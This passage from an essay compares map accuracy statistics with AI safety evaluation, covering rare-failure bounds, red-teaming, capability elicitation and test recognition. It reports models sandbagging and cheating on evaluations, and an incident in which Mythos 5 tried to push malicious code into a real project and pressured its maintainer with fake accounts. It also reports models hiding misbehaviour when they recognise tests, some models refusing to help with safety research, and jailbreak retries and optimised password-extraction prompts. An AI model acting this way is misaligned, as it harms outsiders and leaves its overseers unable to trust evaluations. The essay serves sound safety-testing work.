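upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a sample of 100 cases contains no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 3.0%. At any higher rate, a sample that size would contain at least one error more than 95% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound for n cases is close to 3/n for all but small samples, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

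| Clean cases | Bound in the mapping guidelines | Exact one-sided bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20** | 10.9% | 13.9% | 15% |
| **50** | 4.5% | 5.8% | 6% |
| **100** | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3% |

The guidelines use Klaschka and Reiczigel's 2021 method. Its figures here equal 1 − 0.10^(1/n), so if the true rate were exactly at the bound, a clean sample would turn up 10% of the time. A common adjustment called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, gives the same figures. Other methods are stricter. A two-sided 95% interval usually allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side, which raises the exact bound for 100 clean cases to 3.6%. Zhang and colleagues used another standard formula, the Wilson interval, in their study of the coffee-ordering chatbot and got 3.7%. The exact one-sided bound is a sensible default for a safety claim because it keeps the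 chance of false reassurance at 5%.

To support a claim that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, by the rule of three. A test planned to allow one failure needs about 47,400 trials. StrongREJECT, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 313 questions, so a clean result on it supports only a claim that the failure rate is below about 1%. Even at 1 in 10,000, a system that handles a million daily conversations would fail 100 times a day.

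### Similar prompts

These bounds assume that the cases are independent. Kaplan's test of whether a model accepts being stopped has 30 questions, each in six wordings. If a model passed all 180 cases, treating them as independent would give an upper bound of 1.7%. But a model that passes one wording of a question will probably pass the others. If only the 30 questions are counted as independent, the bound is 9.5%.

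More generally, the bound is about three times the design effect divided by n. The design effect can't be estimated from a test that finds no dangerous behaviour, because results that never vary don't show how alike related cases are. Unless earlier tests have measured it, it is safest to count each group of related prompts once.

Repeating the same prompt does help show whether the model will always refuse it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on the 313 StrongREJECT requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the likeliest next word, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers let its wording vary at random and collected 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

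Some of this increase could come from mistakes by the automated judge. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag about 63% of the requests at least once even if the model never complied. But the judge flagged only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo, so false alarms at a similar rate can't explain most of Llama's 74%.

### Detectors that miss failures

If a detector catches only a share s of the failures, a clean test limits only the rate of failures that the detector would catch. The bound on the true rate is then about

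3 / (n × s).

If a detector finds no failures in 30,000 cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.25 in 10,000 if it catches 80% of failures, and 5 in 10,000 if it catches 20%. A detector with zero sensitivity gives no bound. This may be true of the automated gate in Zhang and colleagues' study, which missed all 23 confirmed defects.

The tester needs known failures to measure sensitivity, and when failures are rare, one solution is to plant some. If a detector catches all of 10 planted failures, its sensitivity is at least 0.05^(1/10), or 74%, by the same reasoning as before. The bound from 30,000 clean cases is then about 1.35 in 10,000, with at least 90% confidence, because the two bounds each have a 5% chance of being wrong. This works only if the planted failures are as hard to spot as real ones. Kaplan also cites a 2026 paper by Feng and colleagues on certifying that failures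 are rarer than a chosen limit when the AI judge makes mistakes. This certification requires calibrating the judge.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI stated their assumptions about detection before looking for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. They predicted that no new kind would occur in more than 0.00286% of ChatGPT responses, about 1 in 35,000. They then audited about 700,000 responses and found no new kinds.

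By the rule of three, 700,000 clean responses would support a much lower limit, about 1 in 233,000. The researchers' limit is higher because they assumed only that the audit would notice any kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds and divided the 5% chance of error among them. A behaviour at their limit would appear about 20 times on average and would have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

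The weak point is the assumption that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten times. The only evidence for this assumption is one case from GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The researchers showed in retrospect that their audit would have found this behaviour before release, but note that it was relatively common.

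### Rare omissions in a large stratum

In the earlier example of forest loss, the map shows no loss on 98% of the region, and interpreters check 400 points there. Each point represents about 0.25% of the region (98% / 400). A single missed clearing in the sample therefore adds about 0.25 percentage points to the estimated loss, although the map shows loss on only 2% of the region.

If the map missed loss at 1 in 400 places in that stratum, the sample has a 37% chance of containing no missed loss, a 37% chance of containing one case and a 26% chance of containing more.

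When the sample contains none of the missed loss, the estimate is too low. It also looks more precise than it is, because the area where the map shows no loss adds nothing to the standard error. If interpreters confirm 80 of the 100 points where the map shows loss, the assessor reports loss on 1.6% of the region, plus or minus 0.16 points. But if they find no loss at the 400 points where the map shows none, missed loss could still cover up to about 0.73% of the region, so the total could be as high as 2.3%.

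The buffer stratum described earlier, a narrow strip around the mapped loss, can reduce this problem. Pixels on the edge of a clearing are easy to misclassify because they contain both trees and bare ground. Tyukavina and colleagues use a one-pixel buffer in their illustration and cite a 2020 paper by Olofsson and colleagues that discusses how wide the buffer should be.

Suppose the buffer covers 3% of the region and receives 100 of the 400 sample points. A missed clearing found there adds only 0.03 percentage points to the estimate. One found in the remaining 95% of the region adds 0.32 percentage points, more than before, because only 300 sample points now cover that area. The buffer therefore helps only if it contains most of the missed loss. Widening it will catch more of the loss, but each sample point inside it will represent more land.

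For an AI system, the buffer would need to contain the apparently harmless cases most likely to be hidden failures. A tester could look for them among the cases a monitor scored just below the flagging threshold, as in the earlier audit. The tester could also repeat a prompt many times to estimate how often the model misbehaves, even if the recorded answer was harmless.

Similarity to known failures seems a less reliable guide. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request can change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Map assessors have a physical reason to look near the edges of clearings, but an AI system's unknown failures may look nothing like its known ones. In the earlier fraud-detection experiment, the prediction program had rated some of the frauds as very unlikely. A tester who uses a buffer should therefore still check a good number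 of cases outside it.

### Forecasting from near misses

When failures are too rare for any affordable sample, researchers can try to extrapolate from cases where the model came close to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start by estimating each test query's elicitation probability p, which is the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert each probability into a score,

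ψ = −log(−log p),

and take the ten highest scores. Then they fit a straight line,

log S = aψ + b,

where S is the share of queries that score above ψ. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one particular sentence, which takes much less computation than collecting thousands of answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

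Across all the sizes tested, the paper reports that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten and that the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

Many small risks can also add up. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%. Jones and colleagues found that this combined risk could be high even when no single query was likely to produce a harmful answer.

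Their method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real queries, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested it on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

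They explain how a rare kind of prompt can cause this. In another of their experiments, people try to extract a secret password from a model, and 0.32% of the prompts contain text that a program has optimised to break the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, but a deployment set of 891 usually contains at least one. When the test set has none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and a line fitted to those scores can't predict how dangerous the optimised prompts are. Jones and colleagues generated all their queries for each substance from a single instruction, so their data probably contained fewer prompts that differed this sharply from the rest.

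Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model until the forecasts become accurate. This reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment, and a gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. They acknowledge that a model trained this way could lower its risk scores without becoming safer, and recommend checking it with measurements not used in training.

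### Making rare failures common, then correcting for it

Stratified sampling draws more heavily from risky cases and weights the results to match. Importance sampling does the same with a model's answers. To estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one request, Angell and colleagues alter its internal activity to make an unsafe version of it, and collect answers from that version. Their estimate is

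(1/k) Σ h_i × (chance that the original gives answer i) / (chance that the unsafe version gives it),

where k is the number of answers and h_i is 1 if answer i is harmful and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts for only a hundredth.

With 500 answers, the method could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. An ordinary sample of 500 would usually contain no harmful answers at that rate. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy. It requires access to the model's internals and a judge that can recognise the harmful answers. Each estimate applies to only one request, so the tester still has to decide which requests to study.

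*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two ways to estimate how often random inputs trigger a rare output in small models. One searches for inputs that trigger the output and weights them by how likely they are to occur. The other fits a probability distribution to the model's internal scores and extrapolates. Both were more accurate than ordinary sampling, and the search-based method was the most accurate.

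A later comparison, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), is less encouraging about the search. It used models with one, two and four layers and outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest outputs, the search methods often found no trigger and returned an estimate of zero. The main extrapolation method tended to estimate too high, especially for these outputs.

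The researchers' own method divides a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If a tenth of the remaining cases pass each step, six steps give a probability of 1 in a million. The method's estimates were closer to the truth on average than those from the extrapolation method, but more scattered. The extrapolation method ranked higher when the researchers penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates.

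An estimate of zero is the worst of these errors for a safety test, because it looks like a clean result. Even the reference values are uncertain for events this rare, because they come from about 4.3 billion random inputs, which would contain only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event. The test also defines an event as a single word or word fragment becoming the model's top choice, which is far simpler than an AI system sabotaging a project.

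Rare-event estimates also depend on the population being tested. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 language models would consume extreme amounts of resources, and the estimates varied substantially with both the model and the set of prompts.

### Why a low average doesn't stop an attacker

All these rates are averages over some set of inputs. If w(x) is the share of ordinary use made up by prompt x, and p(x) is the chance that it causes a failure, the average failure rate is

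Σ w(x) p(x).

Even when the average is low, p(x) can be high for a prompt with a tiny w(x). Suppose one prompt in a hundred million always gets a model to help with a cyberattack. It adds almost nothing to the average, and a random sample of 30,000 prompts has only a 0.03% chance of including it. But an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly and publish it for others.

A map's errors don't move, and most people who use the map don't look for them. But if illegal loggers knew where a deforestation map misses clearings, they could cut trees there, and the map would miss it despite being 99% accurate.

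Attackers can also retry a request that seldom works. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 3,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. Retrying matters most when the attacker can easily tell which answer is useful, as with a program that either breaks into a computer or doesn't.

A tester can estimate a rate that is relevant to attacks by sampling attackers instead of prompts. Suppose the tester draws 60 people at random from a register of security professionals, gives each 40 hours to break the model's safeguards, and none succeeds. The exact upper bound on the share of people on the register who would succeed with that much effort is then below 5%. But nobody has a register of real attackers, and one success may be enough if the method spreads.

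### Red-teaming and systematic quality control

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail. Mapping has a similar practice called systematic quality control, which Mayaux and colleagues first documented in 2006 when they checked a global land cover map for the year 2000. Reviewers divide the map into a grid, compare each cell by eye with reference data, and record the type of error, the landscape pattern and the mix of land cover.

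They are looking for gross errors, such as a cluster of false forest in a desert. A user would notice the cluster at once, but it may cover too little land to affect the accuracy estimate from a random sample. Tyukavina and colleagues recommend looking for these errors before the map is finished, so that its makers can correct them, and treat the search as an addition to the random sample.

Red-teaming is useful for the same reason, since one successful attack proves a weakness exists and gives the developer something to fix. But red-teaming can't show how common failures are. If 40 of 200 attacks succeed, the 20% success rate depends on which attacks the red team chose to try.

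Williams and colleagues' data show how poorly such tests can track real use. OpenAI has a set of difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.1 produced hateful content in response to 15.9% of the relevant prompts, compared with 0.038% of its responses in real use, a ratio of about 420. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 2.1% and 0.018%, a ratio of about 120, so no fixed conversion factor would have worked for both models.

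Tests using prompts about extremism found no dangerous behaviour in any of the four models tested, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. In real use, automated graders flagged extremist content at rates from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 responses. Some of these flags could be false alarms, but the test results did not reflect the rises and falls in the measured rate.

The researchers compared these prompts with a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, in which the new model wrote the next response. They looked at 13 cases where the real rate of some kind of prohibited content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The random sample predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Three of the six cases that the difficult prompts got wrong were the clean extremism results.

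For GPT-5.4, forecasts from the random sample were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They also underestimated how often the calculator behaviour occurred by a factor of 21, mainly because the simulation didn't match real use closely enough. The researchers suspect that the mismatch came mainly from generating the responses with a different software pipeline from the one that serves users. They also point out that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million.

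A clean red-teaming result is weaker evidence than a clean quality control check of a map. Map reviewers look at every cell of the grid, so they cover the whole map at that scale, but a red team can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts. Jones and colleagues note that automated searches can miss a behaviour by looking at the wrong kind of attack or settling on a poor solution. Such searches can also find failures so rare that they would never come up in practice. A report of a clean red-teaming result should therefore state who took part, how long they spent, what access they had and which kinds of attack they tried.

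A red team's successes can also improve the random sample. Suppose the team finds that a model gives dangerous advice when someone splits a request across several messages. The tester can treat ordinary conversations with that pattern as a separate stratum, sample it heavily, and estimate how often the failure occurs in normal use. The developer should fix the weakness even if the failure almost never occurs there, because an attacker could start exploiting it at any time.

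## Which parts of dangerous-capability testing have no counterpart in mapping?

The mapping methods described so far depend on three facts that assessors rarely need to state: a finished map gives the same label however hard anyone works to check it, checking doesn't change the land, and in most places somebody can go and see what is there. A tester who wants to know whether an AI system could help cause severe harm can't rely on any of these.

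### A score depends on how hard the tester tries

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has measured how much results change with computation. Computation is usually counted in tokens, the words or word fragments that a model reads or writes. *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks in one cybersecurity suite only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' time horizon, here set at an 80% success rate instead of 50%, from roughly 2 hours to 14.

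Progress also looked faster at the larger token budget, where the trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts them off first, and newer models have improved most on these tasks.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared several benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets than usual and let them submit up to 999 answers per run. The gains are averages across models, in percentage points.

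| Benchmark | Usual limit and raised limit, in tokens | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FrontierMath** (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| **Humanity's Last Exam** | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| **TerminalBench** (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| **SWE-Bench Pro** (programming) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
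| **HealthBench** (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two columns overlap, so adding them would count some successes twice. The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems. On the software benchmarks, testers already allow large budgets, which leaves less to gain from increasing them. SWE-Bench Pro may have a further limit because some of its tasks are broken, and more computation won't help a model solve them.

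A tester can miss an improvement by varying the wrong test condition. On HealthBench, tokens beyond the usual limit made almost no difference, but repeated submissions raised the share of runs above a pass mark by 14 percentage points.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if at least one of its submissions was right. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether the user can tell which one is right. An attacker often can, but a patient with five different answers doesn't know which to follow. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told after each one whether it was correct, and 9.3 points without that feedback.

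The study deliberately used simple methods and did not compare different sets of tools. It describes the gains as a lower bound on what such methods can bring out.

### Why random sampling doesn't estimate a maximum

A claim that a model can't do something dangerous is a claim about its best performance. Let s(c) be the share of tasks the model solves in configuration c, which covers the prompts, tools, budget, number of attempts and any further training. The quantity of interest is then

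capability = max s(c), over every configuration c that a person of concern could afford.

A random sample of tasks gives an unbiased estimate of s(c) for the configuration the tester used, but no information about configurations nobody tried. Testing randomly chosen configurations wouldn't solve this, because the result would describe typical performance, while a determined user searches for the best configuration and keeps using it.

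The limit on resources is necessary because even random guessing solves some tasks given unlimited attempts. In a July note, METR (2026) treats a score as a function of the resources used, which can be money, time or tokens. A tester can then compare what an AI agent and a person each achieve for 1,000 dollars.

The average success rate on single attempts is a poor guide to this kind of capability. Suppose two models each solve 10% of tasks on the first attempt. Model A has a 10% chance on every task, while model B always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest. With ten independent attempts per task, A would solve on average 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, of the tasks, and B would still solve 10%.

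Testers can at least establish a lower limit on what a model can do. Suppose they try 30 configurations on 100 practice tasks, and the best one solves 62. That result is partly luck, for the same reason that the best of 20 classifiers looks better than it is. So they run the winning configuration once on 100 fresh tasks, drawn at random, and it solves 54. The one-sided 95% lower bound is about 46%, so they can say with some confidence that the model can solve at least 46% of tasks of this kind, but no similar calculation gives an upper limit.

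The floor means little without a description of the test configuration. A usable statement might be that a named version of the model solved 54% of the tasks with its safeguards off, access to a command line, and 50 million tokens and one attempt per task. Ulurmak and Kurban call for testers to fix the number of attempts in advance and lock the model version. McFadyen and colleagues want testers to report the whole curve of score against computation, so that readers can see whether the score was still rising when the test stopped.

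A flat curve is better evidence of a limit than a single score, but it applies only to the model tested and the way the tester used the budget. UK AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the tokens that evaluations typically allow. A budget that was large enough for one generation of models may therefore be too small for the next.

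### When a model recognises a test

A forest pixel reflects the same light whether or not an assessor has sampled it, but an AI agent can investigate the environment it is tested in. In April 2026, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, an agent in one of the institute's sandboxes (closed-off test environments) worked out which organisation was running it and inferred who one of the human operators was, despite measures the institute had taken to prevent this.

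A model that recognizes it is being tested can bias the result in either direction. If it suspects a test of its conduct, it may behave better. If it believes the people and computers around it are fake, it may behave worse because it sees no harm in doing so. On a test of ability, a model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or it may cheat, which inflates its score. In July 2026 the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

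Sandbagging is hard to identify because a model that won't solve a task may give the same wrong answer as one that can't. The institute has tested ten detection methods in an auditing game, in which one team prepares models that hide an ability and another tries to spot them. Open refusal is easier to see but also lowers a score. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to help with the research.

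### The AISI testing incident

In July 2026 a cybersecurity test at UK AISI affected people outside the institute. The models had to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters to see what the models could do. The technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos 5 model took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

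In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm.

During that run, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined how far this belief explained the attack. They took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real outsider, and let the model continue in a simulation.

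With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 31%). A test made up of direct questions would have made the model look much safer than it was. Five of the six other models in this experiment showed a similar gap, though for some the gap depended on the question's wording.

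The researchers then built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them, again with a task that gave no permission to attack outsiders.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main stated reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Mythos 5** | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| **Opus 4.8** | 8% | Practical obstacles |
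| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| **Opus 5** | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| **Mythos 5.1** | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| **Opus 5.5** | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| **GPT-5.5** | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 got the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because of an obstacle, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have continued. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected far more often that they were in a test of alignment. Mythos 5 mentioned that possibility in only 2% of its runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given.

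The institute's researchers therefore can't say whether the newer models behave better or are just better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on the explanation.

Leaving out the runs in which a model mentions a test doesn't necessarily correct for the model recognizing tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 runs, and all 10 are among the 100 runs in which it doesn't mention a test. Its rate of misbehavior is 1% overall and 10% in those 100 runs, but either figure could differ from the rate in real use. The model may have become suspicious in just those runs where it was most tempted to misbehave, and it may have had suspicions that it never wrote down. Map assessors have the same problem when they drop the sites that a field team couldn't reach.

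GPT-6 Astra's 32% could instead be higher than the rate in a real setting, because its reasoning stated in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fake. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat misbehaviour as important evidence, even when the model says it is in a simulation. The incident supports this advice, because Mythos 5 wrongly took the maintainer to be simulated. A tester who excused every attack on a supposedly simulated person would have excused that attack too.

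Good behaviour is harder to interpret. In separate tests, UK AISI examined whether models would continue sabotage that had already begun. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. UK AISI urged caution about these results, partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated.

### Test sets drawn from real use

Testers can make a test harder for a model to recognize by taking situations from real use instead of inventing them. A model can respond only to what it receives, so if the test inputs have the same distribution as the real ones and nothing else reveals the test, the model will misbehave at the same average rate in testing as in real use. Random sampling then works again, even for a model disposed to deceive the tester.

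The largest example so far is OpenAI's simulation of ChatGPT use, described earlier, in which new models continued past conversations. It predicted the direction of large changes in prohibited content well, but was less reliable at predicting the actual rates.

Smaller projects use the same idea. The institute's RealityTest benchmark checks whether AI systems admit to being AI, drawing on the ways real users ask, in five languages and in both text and speech. For their sabotage study, Souly and colleagues simulated a coding assistant working inside an AI company. They report that none of the models could reliably tell the simulation's transcripts from real ones.

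A model that cannot reliably tell test transcripts from real ones may still recognise some of them. Suppose a model has to sort 200 transcripts, half of them real, and gets 110 right. Its score of 55%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, is compatible with guessing. A tester would expect the same score if the model knew the answer for a tenth of the transcripts and guessed the rest. If serious misbehaviour is rare, recognising a tenth of the transcripts could be enough for the model to hide it.

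Past conversations also contain the older model's replies. A person who got a poor answer may have rephrased the question or given up, and might have asked for something quite different if the new model had been replying from the start. The simulation tests the new model's next response, but not the full conversations people would have with it.

Agents are harder to test this way because something has to respond to each action they take. The institute's follow-up to its incident started from a real transcript, but a simulator with no internet access supplied the responses from then on. GPT-6 Astra detected the simulation so often that the researchers excluded the model from that analysis. Real internet access would remove the signs of simulation but could let the agent harm real people, so the institute no longer allows it by default.

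People's past use of a model is an even weaker guide to its dangerous capabilities. Ordinary users seldom ask for help with a weapon, and they don't spend weeks finding the best tools and prompts the way an expert attacker might.

### Measuring the help a model gives

Testers can't check a claim about biological weapons by waiting to see whether a model helps someone make one, so they use a proxy, something they can measure and hope is related to the harm. Mappers also use proxies, such as a formula that estimates a forest's biomass from the diameters of its trunks, but they can check the formula by felling and weighing a few trees.

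Exam-style questions are the cheapest proxy. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. This didn't establish whether a novice with such a model could do laboratory work that they couldn't do otherwise. That difference is called uplift. In a controlled trial, researchers assign people at random to work with or without AI and compare the shares who succeed, often as a risk ratio:

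risk ratio = success rate with AI / success rate without AI.

Uplift was large in a trial whose tasks required only a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people without a scientific background did the written tasks, and 47 people with a scientific background did the programming tasks. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outperformed experts on some tasks.

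The largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had a different result. Its 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 of them had AI models and the internet, and 76 had only the internet. They worked alone on five tasks that model the work of producing a virus. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

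| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Completed all three core tasks** | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| **Typical task, estimated from all the tasks together** | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The result for the core tasks was not statistically significant, but this does not show that AI made no difference. The interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to more than two and a half times that rate. Only nine people in total succeeded, so a few more successes in one group would have changed the estimate a lot.

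The trial's power, its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, was low. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of a significant result. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The 77 forecasters and experts whom Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed beforehand, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, also expected more successes. Hong and colleagues report their forecasts as 12% without AI and 27% with it.

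The second row comes from a statistical model, fitted after the trial, that pools the tasks. It gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps on a typical task and suggests that an average effect above about 2.6-fold is unlikely. (Both upper limits happen to be 2.62.) This result is more informative than the main one, but it depends on the model's assumptions about how similar the tasks are.

Measures of partial progress support the same conclusion. The AI group did better at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and 68.8% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Together, the results suggest that mid-2025 models gave novices a modest benefit.

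To show that uplift is small, a trial has to rule out a large effect. Suppose the researchers decide in advance that it would be worrying if AI doubled the success rate. If 6.6% succeed without AI and AI makes no difference, they would need roughly 370 people in each group for an 80% chance that the one-sided 95% upper bound on the ratio of success rates falls below 2. If 30% succeeded without AI, about 60 people in each group would be enough. Easier tasks therefore give clearer results, but they are less like the harm the trial is supposed to represent.

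Random assignment justifies comparing the two groups, much as a random draw of pixels justifies an estimate for a map, but it doesn't make the participants a random sample of any larger population. Most of these volunteers were undergraduates in the Boston area, and nobody knows how closely they resemble the people who might misuse a model. An average over 77 novices also gives little information about the few people a model might help most.

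The low success rate may also be weaker evidence of poor laboratory skill than it first seemed. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined participants' notebooks from a DNA assembly task. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so most seemed to have failed at the lab work. But many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, which puts the success rate for the lab work as high as 41%, rather than 21%.

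Those 29 may have been more able than the rest, so better advice might not have brought everyone else up to 41%. Still, much of the failure happened at a step where a model could have helped, and the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A trial of the newer models could find a larger effect.

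### What better design can repair

A tester can fix some of these problems with time and money. Publishing the configuration and a curve of results takes almost no extra work once the runs are done. Larger trials with more achievable tasks would narrow the intervals. Researchers could also keep the questions that trial participants asked and put them to each new model, which would show within days whether the advice had improved. This would help them decide when to run another trial, but it wouldn't replace one, because people ask different follow-up questions when the answers are better.

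Realistic tests can make a model less likely to recognize that it is being tested, but testers have to check this again for every new model. A result from a model that couldn't tell a simulation from real work doesn't carry over to a successor that can. Testers can also set a lower bound on what a model can do and raise it as they find better configurations.

Evaluators can't get an upper bound in the same way, because the set of configurations that other people will invent has no sampling frame. They also can't confirm that a model would behave the same when it is sure that nobody is testing it, since any observation they arrange is a kind of test. And they can't calibrate a proxy against catastrophes that haven't happened. Trials can show how well exam questions predict laboratory success, but the step from laboratory success to an actual attack also depends on money, materials, intentions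 and the chance of getting caught. A confidence interval from the laboratory therefore covers only part of the uncertainty, and a decision about whether to release a model has to rely on judgement for that last step.

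## Did mapping's standards change what map makers do, and could AI adopt them?

CEOS, the committee of space agencies behind the mapping guidelines, can't stop anyone from publishing an unchecked map. Its land cover work relies on volunteers, two or three of whom lead it at a time. They keep a public list of well-validated maps. To be listed, a map must normally have reached at least the second of four validation stages. Tyukavina and colleagues describe the stages for land cover roughly as follows.

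| Stage | What the assessment involves |
|---|---|
| **1** | Reference data from a sample that may be small, may not be random and may not cover the whole period mapped |
| **2** | A probability sample, typically of more than 30 places, that covers the whole period, with methods and results in a peer-reviewed publication |
| **3** | The same, done and described according to agreed good practice, with standard errors for overall accuracy and for each class |
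| **4** | A stage 3 assessment that the makers update for every new version or added year |

A map can skip stages. Tyukavina and colleagues want every new global map to go straight to stage 3, and to stage 4 if its makers keep updating it.

The guidelines include three reporting tables, one each for the sampling design, the response design and the analysis. A shared dataset with many interpreters should record who labelled each place, when, how, and with what confidence.

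Tyukavina and colleagues advise map makers to plan the assessment before starting the map and to give it at least 30% of the project's budget. The 2006 protocol had already recommended a third.

### Checking a map again after the land has changed

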